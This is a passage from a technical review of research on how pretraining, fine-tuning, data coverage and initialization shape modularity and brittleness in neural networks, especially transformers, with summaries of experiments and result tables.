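where the sum runs over the operations and p is how often each one occurs there. If two operations are equally common in training but one makes up 90% of the test, the shift is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. Accuracy fell steadily as the average shift grew, even for networks that trained on intermediate results. Equivalences made the decline steeper, because they encouraged shortcuts that then failed.

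Coverage probably explains some of the scores above, although Pruthi and colleagues did not test SCAN or COGS. "Jump" and "hedgehog" each appear in only one context in training, an extreme gap in coverage. "Turn left" is easier because other commands, such as "walk left", also produce a left turn. A low score on "jump" may therefore reflect the narrow data as much as the network.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, show that broader coverage in training can let a transformer combine facts it otherwise almost never combines. They trained a transformer from scratch on artificial facts that it had to combine, such as who someone's wife is and when she was born. It could combine facts that had appeared in combinations during training, but almost never those it had seen only on their own. When they also presented each individual fact in the position it would occupy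 as the second step of a combination, the network learned to combine these facts too, even though they had added no new combinations. This worked only when both groups of facts appeared in the new format.

Nobody can calculate coverage or equivalence for a pretrained model without knowing what was in its pretraining text, so the problem with "hedgehog" applies to whole procedures as well as words. Pruthi and colleagues could control only the fine-tuning data when they taught Llama3-8B, a pretrained language model, to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy rose substantially when that data included other programs that did the same job as those in the test, even after the researchers replaced the function names with random strings. Accuracy barely improved for jobs with no equivalent in the fine-tuning data.

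## Teaching a pretrained model an unfamiliar task

Researchers can reduce the problem of unknown pretraining text by choosing a task that the text is unlikely to contain. Lin (2024), in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, chose a task that neuroscientists use to study how animals make decisions. Lin trained a pretrained GPT-2 and a randomly initialized GPT-2 on the task, then compared how the two models solved it.

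### Motion or colour

Each prompt names a cue, either motion or colour, and then gives four numbers: the evidence for leftward motion, rightward motion, green and red. If the cue is motion, the model should choose the direction with more evidence. If the cue is colour, it should choose left when there is more evidence for green and right when there is more for red. For example, if the numbers are 0.3 for left, 0.7 for right, 0.6 for green and 0.4 for red, the correct answer is "right" after a motion cue and "left" after a colour cue.

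Pretraining did not make GPT-2 less accurate. The model trained from scratch needed about ten times as many examples to reach the same accuracy.

Lin then switched off each attention head in turn. In the fine-tuned model, accuracy dropped most when certain heads in the later layers were off. The same heads mattered under different fine-tuning settings, and what they attended to had no obvious connection with the task. In the model trained from scratch, only heads in the first layer mattered much, and these attended to the numbers in the prompt. Lin concludes that the fine-tuned model relied on general language mechanisms from pretraining, while the model trained from scratch learned a mechanism for this task.

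That is plausible, but Lin did not check whether removing the later heads also damaged other uses of language. Any response other than "choose left" or "choose right" counted as wrong, so some of those heads may only have helped the model write a valid answer. The experiment also doesn't show which model was more modular, because that would require a second task that the model could still do after the heads were removed.

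Nor does it show which was more brittle. Lin tested the fine-tuned models on numbers drawn from different ranges, and their accuracy there closely tracked their accuracy on the training data. There is no matching test for the models trained from scratch. The two models whose heads Lin compared also differed in more than their starting weights:

| | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 8,000 | 200,000 |
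| Passes through the examples | 12 | 50 |
| Largest gap between paired numbers | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The model trained from scratch processed about 100 times as many examples in total, which could account for some of the difference in its heads.

### A wrapper around an old ability

Relying on old mechanisms can be harmful if they only appear to fit the new task. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They taught small transformers several tasks in pretraining, including counting how often a given letter appears in a string, and then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b.

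In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. This shortcut works on "baabb", which has two a's and three b's, but on "abbbb" it gives 2 instead of 4.

Pretraining could make the network brittle or protect it from the shortcut, depending on which ability it had strengthened. When only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining asked for the number of b's, the fine-tuned network was accurate only on strings with one more b than a. When b had been more common, the network learned to count b's properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. Jain and colleagues did not train a network from scratch on the strings with the pattern, so we don't know which rule such a network would have learned.

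They then found that deleting just 5 to 15 units from a network that had learned the shortcut restored its ability to count a's but lowered its accuracy on the new task. They call this small addition a wrapper, because it changes what the network does with an old ability without changing the ability itself. Wrappers were clearest when the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate. A higher rate sometimes changed the underlying computation.

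The old ability also returned quickly with further training. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, networks relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 if b had been rare. A comparison network pretrained to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, even with the higher learning rate, so when b had been rare, relearning took only about a third fewer steps than learning from scratch.

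Jain and colleagues found something similar in language models trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. These are the results for one version of the fine-tuning, with a model that had never seen twists in pretraining as a control:

| Steps of retraining | Stories with a twist, ability suppressed | Stories with a twist, never pretrained on twists |
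|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike before retraining, but one of them had evidently kept most of what it needed to write twists.

A wrapper is modular in one direction, because deleting it leaves the old ability intact. But deleting the old ability would probably break the shortcut, which works by adding one to the network's count of a's. These networks were therefore partly modular and also brittle.

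### The same circuit or a rewired one

Larger language models can also keep their old mechanisms after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared how Llama-7B, a pretrained language model, and three fine-tuned versions of it keep track of objects. A prompt states which object is in each of seven boxes, such as "the apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the" for the model to complete. Two of the fine-tuned versions had trained on arithmetic, which also improved their accuracy on the box task.

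In Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that was as accurate as the whole model. Some heads find the position of the right object in the prompt, others pass that position along, and a final group uses it to fetch the object. The researchers then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Whole model | The 72 heads from Llama-7B |
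|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic, small add-on weights | 82% | 73% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Guessing would give 14%, and random sets of heads scored about zero. The original circuit was still present and had improved, but it did not account for all of the gain. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models for circuits from scratch, they found about 175 heads in each, including most of the original ones. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

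They also copied the output of the object-fetching heads from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic into Llama-7B, which raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. The two models must still have encoded information in compatible ways, or the copied output would not have helped.

But Llama-7B could already do this task fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose five kinds of mathematics problem on which a pretrained model scored only 16% to 40%. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights raised these scores to between 79% and 100%. When the researchers fine-tuned it by training small add-on weights, the connections between components in its circuits changed two to three times as much as the set of components. Most of the changes in connections were in the middle layers.

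Wang and colleagues contrast this with Prakash and colleagues' earlier finding that fine-tuning mainly adds components to an existing circuit. But Prakash and colleagues tracked which heads belonged to the circuit, while Wang and colleagues selected the most important 5% of connections. A component stays in such a circuit as long as any one of its selected connections does, so the set of components will tend to look more stable than the set of connections. Both studies could be right about their own tasks.

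A model can also keep the same components without keeping a skill. Before fine-tuning, the circuits that Wang and colleagues found reproduced at least 77% of the model's behaviour by their measure, but most of the model's answers were wrong. Those circuits therefore can't have been reliable ways to solve the problems.

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs that a model reuses parts when a problem has two steps, such as (61 − 45) × 45. They found one circuit for addition and subtraction and another for multiplication and division, then combined the two. Of the 100 most important connections in the combined circuit, 69 were also among the top 100 for two-step problems. The two separate circuits shared 51 of their top 100. A better control would have combined the circuits for two unrelated tasks and compared the result with the two-step circuit.

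A training experiment gives some support for reuse. The pretrained model solved 0.9% of the two-step problems. The researchers fine-tuned it with extra trainable weights in five layers, and accuracy depended on how they chose those layers:

- 67.2% when they used the circuit for two-step problems.
- 65.5% when they used the combined circuit.
- 62.3% when they picked the layers at random.

The combined circuit therefore helped identify where the model needed to change. The researchers did not remove either single-step circuit to see whether the two-step skill depended on it, and neither they nor Prakash and colleagues trained a model from scratch for comparison.

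### The cost of old and new features

Why does fine-tuning sometimes reuse what is there and sometimes build something new? Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked this out for the diagonal linear networks from the first section, in which each feature has its own weights. They assume that pretraining starts from extremely small weights and that fine-tuning resets the output layer. If the reset makes the output weights nearly zero, fine-tuning finds the solution with the lowest total cost, where each feature costs

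p × q(2s ÷ p), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z × arcsinh(z ÷ 2).

Here p is the feature's strength after pretraining and s is its strength after fine-tuning. For example:

| Strength after pretraining | Cost at strength 1 | Cost at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 3.30 |
| 0.01 | 8.62 | 19.99 |

As with the penalty in the first section, the penalty for using a strong pretrained feature is small, but it quadruples when the network uses the feature twice as much. Spreading the work over many strong features therefore incurs a smaller total penalty than relying on one. For a feature that is almost absent after pretraining, doubling its use only slightly more than doubles the penalty. Spreading the work over many new features therefore reduces the total little, and fine-tuning adds only a few. The network can reuse many old features and add a few new ones at the same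 time.

In these networks, the trade-off from the first section between relying on pretrained features and using only a few features is exact. Doubling both p and s leaves their ratio unchanged, so it simply doubles the cost. It follows that

(% change in cost for 1% more use) + (% change in cost for 1% more pretrained strength) = 1,

for very small changes. For strong features the sum is 2 + (−1), and for nearly absent ones it approaches 1 + 0.

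Anguita and colleagues later showed that with other starting weights the sum can be anything from 1 to 2. Very large starting weights give 2 + 0. Fine-tuning then favours neither pretrained features nor a small number of features, and the network gets no benefit from what it learned in pretraining.

Lippl and Lindsey describe a case between the extremes, called nested feature selection, in which fine-tuning picks a small subset of the pretrained features. This is useful when the new task needs only a few of them. In simulations, the researchers pretrained networks on 40 features and fine-tuned them on tasks that used only some of those features. The networks did not learn much faster when the task needed fewer features, unless they shrank all the weights after pretraining.

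Shrinking the weights also helped a ResNet-18 on the 98-class picture test that Anguita and colleagues later used. After fine-tuning, its activity varied along fewer dimensions, nearly all inherited from pretraining. A vision transformer showed this pattern without rescaling, and shrinking or enlarging its weights made it less accurate.

This difference may be related to the results on same-or-different tasks, where ImageNet pretraining made a transformer less brittle and a ResNet-50 more brittle. But the connection is speculative, because Lippl and Lindsey measured only in-distribution accuracy. The formula also fits the shortcut in the counting experiment. Because the a's were a strong feature and the b's a weak one, the formula favors counting the a's and adding one.

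### When every module can read the whole problem

The input a network receives also affects whether it learns separate parts. In Camposampiero and colleagues' work, even a network dedicated to shape received the whole picture, so it could learn to use colour as a clue. Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, tested a language system in which each module receives only its own part of a problem.

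Each system has four modules that share one frozen pretrained language model and one small set of trainable weights. A problem gives a starting number and up to three operations in words, and the numbers wrap around at 17. For example, starting with 4, doubling gives 8, and adding 12 gives 20, which wraps around to 3. The first module reads the starting number and passes a message to the next, which applies an operation and passes on its own message, and so on. Each message is two long lists of numbers.

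Marincat trained ten matched pairs of systems. Both systems in a pair started from the same weights and trained on the same problems in the same order. In one system, each module could read only its own part of the problem and the general question. In the other, every module could read everything. On new sequences of operations, where guessing would give 5.9%, the systems scored:

| | Own part only, all ten systems | Whole problem, nine systems | Whole problem, the tenth system |
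|---|---|---|---|
| Two operations | 80–99% | 5–11% | 57% |
| Three operations | 58–93% | 6–10% | 84% |

The nine systems that failed could apply single operations with 87% to 99% accuracy, even in new wording. They also got every two-operation training sequence right, but they had memorized whole sequences instead of learning to carry out one operation after another.

Some of the new sequences always gave the same answers as a sequence seen in training, a problem Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalence. Marincat therefore rescored the available systems on the 13 of 60 three-operation sequences that had no such match. The systems with restricted modules still scored 55% to 91%, and the nine failing systems stayed near chance.

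Marincat swapped messages between problems to find out what they contained. If a message carries only the running value, one from another problem with the same value should work just as well. In six of the restricted systems, swapping in such a message preserved the correct answer 94% to 100% of the time on problems the system had originally answered correctly. A message with a different value usually changed the answer to the one that follows arithmetically from that value.

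The tenth unrestricted system also depended on its messages, but replacing one with another that stood for the same value preserved the correct answer only 12% to 25% of the time. Its messages must have mixed the running value with other details of the problem. This entangled code did not prevent it from handling new combinations. It scored 84% on new three-operation sequences, compared with 69% for the restricted system it was paired with.

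The restricted systems were modular and could handle new sequences, but they were brittle when extra text became visible. When Marincat let their modules read the whole problem during testing, every system tested fell to about the level of guessing. The tenth unrestricted system fell from 84% to 6% under the opposite change, which stopped its modules from reading the whole problem.

It is also unclear which aspect of the restriction helped. Each restricted module received only its own part of the problem, which identified that part and left less text to process. The unrestricted modules received the whole problem with no label marking their parts. A fairer comparison would label the parts for both systems.

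The training data also mattered. In earlier trials, systems trained only on sequences of several operations failed at single operations and at new sequences. One later system that also trained on single operations could handle new sequences, so Marincat included single operations in the main experiment.

The experiment shows that a system is more likely to memorize whole problems when every module can read them, at least in this design. It can't show whether pretraining encourages memorization, because all these systems used the same pretrained language model. Systems whose modules start with random weights might also memorize whole problems.

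### Six layers from a frozen language model

Fine-tuning can leave the pretrained weights unchanged. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, took six of the 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, a large language model, froze them, and trained only small networks that fed data into these layers and read out the answers. The tasks used strings of bits instead of text. In associative recall, for example, the network reads a list of items and has to return the one that goes with a cue.

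For comparison, Bektursun trained a small two-layer transformer from scratch. It had 6.4 million weights, about as many as the trainable part of one of the Gemma setups. The share of bits each network got wrong was:

| Task and length | Frozen Gemma layers | Small transformer, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Associative recall, 30 | 5.1% | 43.2% |
| Copying, 30 | 19.3% | 6.8% |
| Matching brackets, 30 | 2.7% | 0.1% |
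| Cellular automaton, 20 | 0.01% | 2.2% |
| Cellular automaton, 30 | 25.7% | 16.4% |

The frozen layers succeeded at recall, which the small transformer could not learn beyond very short lists. Even three frozen layers with only 113,000 trainable weights had an error rate of 5.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The small transformer did better than the frozen layers at copying and matching brackets.

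On the cellular automaton task, in which each new bit depends on its two neighbours, the frozen pretrained layers were more accurate than the small transformer within the training range but more brittle outside it. At length 20, the edge of that range, they were almost perfect. At length 30, their error rate was about 26 points higher, compared with a rise of 14 for the small transformer.

The two networks differ greatly in size, however. The frozen layers contain 2.9 billion weights, and Bektursun did not train a network that large from scratch. A frozen transformer of the same width with random weights did worse than Gemma at copying, addition and the cellular automaton, so size alone doesn't explain those results. Bektursun does not report that control for recall.

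Some of Gemma's attention heads seem to do related jobs in English and on the bit tasks. Bektursun scored how strongly each of the 192 heads in the six layers attended to matching words in English sentences. Separately, removing heads one at a time showed which mattered most for four of the bit tasks. Of the five most important heads, four were among the top 38 for matching words. After allowing for different ways of choosing the heads and the cutoff, this would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

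But those four heads do not form a module that can perform the tasks alone. Removing all the other heads reduced performance to about the level of guessing on all four tasks. Removing just those four raised the error on recall only from 5% to 7%, so other heads must have been able to compensate.

Bektursun suggests two explanations for the poor result on brackets. Matching brackets may be easy for a small network trained on that task. Or pretraining on ordinary language may have shaped these layers to handle phrases and grammatical agreement in a way that makes strict bracket matching harder. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to pretrain the same network on different data.

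## Changing what a model is pretrained on, and for how long

Most of the comparisons so far were between networks with and without pretraining. Researchers can also pretrain the same network on different data, or for different lengths of time, and see which changes help or harm it later.

### Pretraining on lists and brackets

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, pretrained small transformers on procedural data, meaning sequences that a simple program generates and that have no subject matter. Each transformer had two layers and trained on one kind of sequence, such as:

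- Set: the network repeats a list without its duplicates, so 1 2 2 becomes 1 2.
- Identity: the network copies a list.
- Stack: the network reads instructions to put items on a pile or take the top one off, then lists what is left.
- Nested brackets: the network predicts the next bracket in sequences like ([{}]).
- Cellular automaton: the network predicts the next row of bits, which follows from the previous row by a fixed rule.

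They then fine-tuned each network on a different task. One was a recall test called needle in a haystack, in which the network reads 30 pairs of markers and values, then sees one of the markers again and must give its value. Networks with random starting weights reached 11.3% accuracy after training on this task, while networks pretrained on four kinds of nested brackets reached 98.3%. Networks pretrained on brackets that matched but did not have to nest reached only 7.3%.

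Pretraining could also do a lot of harm. Networks with random starting weights learned to sort ten numbers with 82.7% accuracy, but those pretrained on copying lists reached only 19.9%.

To find out which parts of a pretrained network were useful, Shinnick and colleagues copied only some of its weights into a new network and gave the rest random values. They then fine-tuned the whole network as before. Accuracy on the recall task was:

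| Pretraining | Whole network copied | Attention layers only | Blocks of ordinary units only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Identity | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Stack | 55.2% | 98.9% | 7.1% |
| Nested brackets | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Cellular automaton | 10.5% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

Set pretraining evidently taught the attention layers something useful for recall, but other parts of the same network interfered. The two Set averages each mix successful and failed runs. Both have a standard deviation of about 27 points over ten runs, as we would expect if one of the ten runs succeeded with the whole network and nine with the attention layers alone.

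It is less clear whether the harm came from the embeddings or the blocks of ordinary units, because the attention-only networks had new versions of both. Nested brackets show the opposite pattern, in that neither the attention layers nor the ordinary units helped by themselves. So even in networks this small, whether pretraining leaves a useful part that researchers can separate from the rest depends on the data.

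### A network assembled from two sources

Shinnick and colleagues next combined the attention layers from a Set network with the ordinary units from a cellular automaton network, and fine-tuned the result on four tasks. In reversed addition, the digits of each number run backwards, so the network can carry as it writes. The random-start averages are also in Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), *Procedural Pretraining*, a longer study by largely the same group:

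| Starting weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Set, whole network | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| Set, attention layers only | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| Automaton, whole network | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Set attention layers and automaton units | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

Only the assembled network did well on all four tasks. The automaton's units mattered most for reversed addition, where the Set attention layers alone did worse than random weights. Adding the units removed that harm, but results on that task varied too much between runs to show that the assembled network did better than random weights.

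This is a kind of modularity, since the two parts came from different networks and still worked together. But fine-tuning changed all the weights, separately for each task, so together the parts only had to be a good starting point for that training. The test examples came from the same distribution as the training examples, so the results don't measure brittleness.

The benefit depended on what the weights had learned. When Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, most of the gain on recall and addition disappeared. More of the gain on sorting remained, so the sizes of the weights partly explain the benefit on that task. Jiang and colleagues found that pretraining on shuffled sequences gave no benefit, and that a penalty that sharpened attention could not replace procedural data.

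Jiang and colleagues later used procedural data as a short warm-up before ordinary pretraining. After about 2 million procedural tokens, equal to 0.3% of the web text in the full dataset, a model needed only 55% of that text to reach the same error as a model trained on all of it without the warm-up. Keeping only the warmed-up ordinary units reduced this to 42%. For pure program code, the attention layers were more useful to keep. They hoped that learning abstract operations first would keep reasoning separate from factual knowledge, and they cite Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis about entanglement. But they measured only the models' performance and did not test whether reasoning and knowledge were separate inside them.

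### A better random start

In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (October 2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues challenged the case for such warm-ups. They first reproduced an earlier experiment in which a model with 400 million weights trained on patterns from neural cellular automata, whose rules come from random neural networks, and then on about 9 billion tokens of web text. The warm-up lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 5.4%.

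Stern and colleagues then changed the typical size of the starting embeddings from 1 to 0.02. This lowered perplexity by 9.0% in the model without a warm-up, and the difference between it and the warmed-up model vanished. The earlier gain had depended on comparing the warm-up with a poorly chosen random start. They did not retune the amount of automaton data for the new setting, but they did tune it in further experiments with a slightly smaller model. There the warm-up helped when only 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text followed, but with the best starting weights the advantage was gone by a billion tokens.

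They also compared models that used the same total computation. Spending part of it on a warm-up never significantly improved the prediction of English, even when the alternative was repeating the same 100 million tokens. The warm-ups they tested used brackets, neural automata, program code and a made-up language that required looking up earlier values.

One reason may be that models forget the warm-up. Their error on the warm-up data started to rise as soon as ordinary pretraining began. Mixing the same data into every batch prevented this, but did not clearly improve the prediction of English. A model might instead keep the mechanism it learned from brackets, and stop predicting them only because it no longer sees any. Stern and colleagues reply that error on program code rose too, although most of the symbols in code also occur in ordinary text. That makes real forgetting more likely,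 but the wrappers in the previous section show that an ability can seem lost and return after a little retraining. Stern and colleagues did not try such retraining.

Other replications have had mixed results. Stern and colleagues cite one by Riazhskykh and colleagues, who reproduced a gain from brackets under the original conditions but found that it did not persist across model sizes, languages and ways of dividing text into tokens. They also cite larger experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, who found gains on benchmarks but did not claim that the models predicted text better.

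None of this directly contradicts the recall results, because Stern and colleagues did not test Set pretraining or copy selected layers. But it raises a doubt about the 11.3% baseline, because shuffling the pretrained weights tests only the weight sizes that pretraining produced. A model starting from random weights of some other size might have learned recall much better.

### When varied data teach a copying rule

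Procedural data can also show why one dataset teaches a general rule and another a shortcut. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task in which a trigger symbol appears twice in a sequence. After the second trigger, the network has to output the symbol that followed the first. An induction head, a part found in many language models, does this by finding the earlier trigger and copying the symbol after it.

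In the training sequences, the number of filler symbols before the first trigger always equalled the number between the first answer and the second trigger. With three fillers in each gap, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9 and the first answer is at position 5. A network can therefore learn the shortcut of copying position 5 when it reaches position 9. This shortcut fails on a test sequence with one filler in the first gap and five in the second, because the second trigger is still at position 9 but the first answer is at position 3.

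Kawata and colleagues proved that the variety of the training sequences determines which rule a simple transformer learns. They measure it with

R = largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ ÷ sum of all values of q(ℓ)/ℓ,

where q(ℓ) is the share of sequences with ℓ fillers in each place. A lower R means more variety. If every sequence has three fillers, R is 1. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 8, R is (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8), or about 0.27. Longer sequences also lower it, so a range from 13 to 18 gives about 0.20, at a higher computing cost.

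If R is low enough, the network learns the copying rule and handles triggers in any position, but otherwise it fails on some of them. This is because every training sequence strengthens the copying rule, whatever its length, while a rule like "at position 9, copy position 5" is strengthened only by sequences of one length. More trigger symbols make the copying rule harder to learn, because the network has to learn it separately for each trigger. The threshold that R must stay below is therefore inversely proportional to the number of triggers.

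A network trained on a single length still contains a weak version of the copying rule alongside the stronger shortcut, so a brittle network may already have the part it needs to generalize. Similarly, Ahuja and colleagues found one subnetwork for sentence structure and another for word order in the same network.

The proof covers a one-layer transformer that receives the previous symbol as part of its input and takes one large training step on each of its two sets of weights. Kawata and colleagues saw the same trend in a three-layer transformer with ordinary training, though the change between rules was more gradual. They call the training "pretraining", but every network started from scratch and none was fine-tuned afterwards. The result is about data and could support either side of the dispute. Ordinary text repeats words at many different distances, which should favour a general copying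 rule. But if two properties nearly always occur together, as in a stop sign, then by the same reasoning more examples should strengthen the conjunction.

### The size of the starting weights

Even with identical data, the starting weights can determine whether a network learns separate parts or memorizes their combination. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024), Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained transformers to apply two operations to a number. The four possible operations were add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. In training, they gave the correct answers for 14 of the 16 ordered pairs. For "subtract 2, then subtract 8", they deliberately gave the wrong answer, subtracting 6 instead of 10. They held out the reverse order, "subtract 8, then subtract 2".

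Given the number 50 and the held-out pair, a network that applies the two operations separately outputs 40. A network that treats the pair as a unit and ignores the order outputs 44, copying the exception. Networks tended to output 40 when their starting weights were small and 44 when they were larger. With still larger starting weights, deep networks also did badly on the pairs they had trained on. GPT-2 showed a similar pattern.

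The two kinds of network also worked differently inside. In a two-layer network that answered 40, the first layer combined the number with each operation separately, and the second layer combined the results. In one that answered 44, the first layer merged the two operations into a single code, and the second layer brought in the number. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weights that start small have to grow during training, which favours the solution that needs the least growth. Learning four operations takes less growth than learning ten unordered pairs. Training from small weights is the rich kind described in the first section, and larger starting weights make it lazier.

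But a learner could reasonably answer 44. All four operations are additions or subtractions, so their order never matters in the other training pairs, and the learner could conclude that it doesn't matter here either. The evidence from inside the networks is a better reason to call one solution more modular than the answers are.

Zhang and colleagues also tested SCAN and COGS, where small starting weights combined with strong weight decay did better on new combinations. On COGS, both settings gave more than 99% in-distribution accuracy with 20,000 training examples, but a large gap remained on the new constructions. Because they changed the weight decay as well, these tests can't show how much the starting weights contributed. Still, a comparison of pretrained and untrained starts has to use a suitable size for the random weights, since a network trained from scratch could look brittle only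 because its weights started too large.

### Three trillion tokens and a worse result

The amount of pretraining can also help or harm. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, copies with more pretraining performed better. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several tests of reasoning and knowledge. It did only as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

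They call this catastrophic overtraining. It appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, but they did not see it in a version with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion. Larger models may avoid the problem, or it may only start later in them. If its onset depends on the number of tokens per weight, the larger model would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

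*EvoLM* (2025) points out that earlier evidence for the benefits of long pretraining came mostly from models tested before any fine-tuning, so it doesn't conflict with these results.

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to progressive sensitivity, meaning that the same change to a model's weights does more damage the longer the model has been pretrained. They pretrained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more after longer pretraining. At first, further pretraining improved the models more than it increased this damage, but beyond some point the added damage outweighed the improvement.

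Fine-tuning had the same effect when the learning rate was fixed. A lower rate did less damage but could leave the model worse at the new task. When Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for each new task, long pretraining still eventually made the models worse at predicting general text in four of six cases, and worse at the new task in two.

They also give a mathematical account for simple two-layer linear networks, which learn the features of their pretraining task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. If a network has d inputs and noise of size γ disturbs its weights, learning one more feature of strength σ changes its error under noise by at least

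(2dγ² − σ) × σ.

Suppose 2dγ² is 1. Learning a feature of strength 3 can then lower the error by as much as 6, but learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by at least 0.25. The weak feature adds little to the network's accuracy, and the noise can damage it too. With more pretraining the network learns more weak features, so at some point further pretraining does harm.

This bears on modularity more than on brittleness, because changing the weights does not test brittleness, as with the skull networks. If a network is entangled, we would expect a change that helps one task to damage others. But random noise helps no task, so the damage it does could simply mean that every ability depends on more exact weights, however separate the abilities are. Springer and colleagues compared longer with shorter pretraining, so even the 3-trillion-token model may be much better than one trained from scratch.

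### The learning rate and the switch to new data

The main cause may be the learning rate rather than the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, so later copies of a model have also trained at lower rates. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* attributes the problem largely to this decay. It argues that low rates let a model settle where its error rises steeply if the weights change, a property called sharpness.

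Two of the models it examines, SmolLM3 and Apertus, kept their learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose dramatically when it fell. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning increased suddenly at the same time. If the number of tokens alone explained these changes, sharpness and damage should have risen steadily throughout pretraining.

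In the newer paper, the researchers estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed, which is nearly the same as Springer and colleagues' test of sensitivity. The two accounts disagree mainly about what makes sensitivity rise. In their small models, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run and still found that longer runs were more sensitive. But longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so this doesn't rule out the learning rate as the cause. The newer paper's evidence is correlational, as its researchers acknowledge.

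Some of the apparent harm from long pretraining comes from the fine-tuning method, since the same pretrained weights can give better or worse results depending on how they are fine-tuned. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) returned to OLMo-1B and replaced the abrupt switch to instruction data with a gradual one. This reduced the damage from long pretraining, as did mixing pretraining examples into the fine-tuning data.

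*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found a related effect in other language models by slightly disturbing networks during training and checking whether they still reached similar solutions. Longer pretraining could make fine-tuning less stable in OLMo and in MultiBERT, a family of older language models, but it made fine-tuning more stable in small image networks.

### Waiting too long to learn a skill

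Long training can also make a new skill harder to acquire, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, studied this with the same kind of copying mechanism as Kawata and colleagues. He trained small language models on plain text that did not lead them to develop an induction mechanism, then switched to a mix with many repeated passages, which did. He varied how long the models waited before the switch. In a model with 70 million weights, the results were:

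| Steps on plain text before the switch | Further steps until the skill appeared |
|---|---|
| 0 | 506 |
| 600 | 1,108 |
| 1,200 | 1,115 |
| 3,600 | Did not appear within 4,400 |

The error on ordinary text fell smoothly throughout and showed no sign of the problem. Networks that began with random weights also failed to learn the skill if the switch came after roughly 3,000 steps. Models with 160 million and 410 million weights could still learn it when the switch came later, after more than 6,000 and 8,000 steps respectively.

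As the models trained longer on plain text, their attention heads became more narrowly focused. Dong proposes that the heads specialize in plain text, leaving too few free to form the new mechanism. To test this, he reset different weights in six models that could no longer learn the mechanism. Each attention head has query and key weights, which determine where it draws information from, and value weights, which determine what information it passes on. Resetting the query and key weights restored learning in all six models. None of them learned the mechanism when he instead reset the value and output weights, or when he reset nothing.

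A large enough share of repeated passages also restored the ability, so the models had not lost it permanently. The skill did not appear at 69% or less, but it appeared in two of three runs at 71% and in both runs at 72% or more. The deadline therefore depends on both the new data and the length of the wait. These experiments mainly cover one mechanism in fairly small models, and most have only a few runs.

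Dong's results seem to conflict with the work on learning rates, in which longer-pretrained models changed more during fine-tuning. Both can be true if pretraining makes existing abilities easy to damage while also using up the heads that a new ability needs. Nobody has yet tested for both effects in the same model. The successful resets show that the obstacle was in a specific set of weights, and that the rest of the pretrained model could stay as it was.

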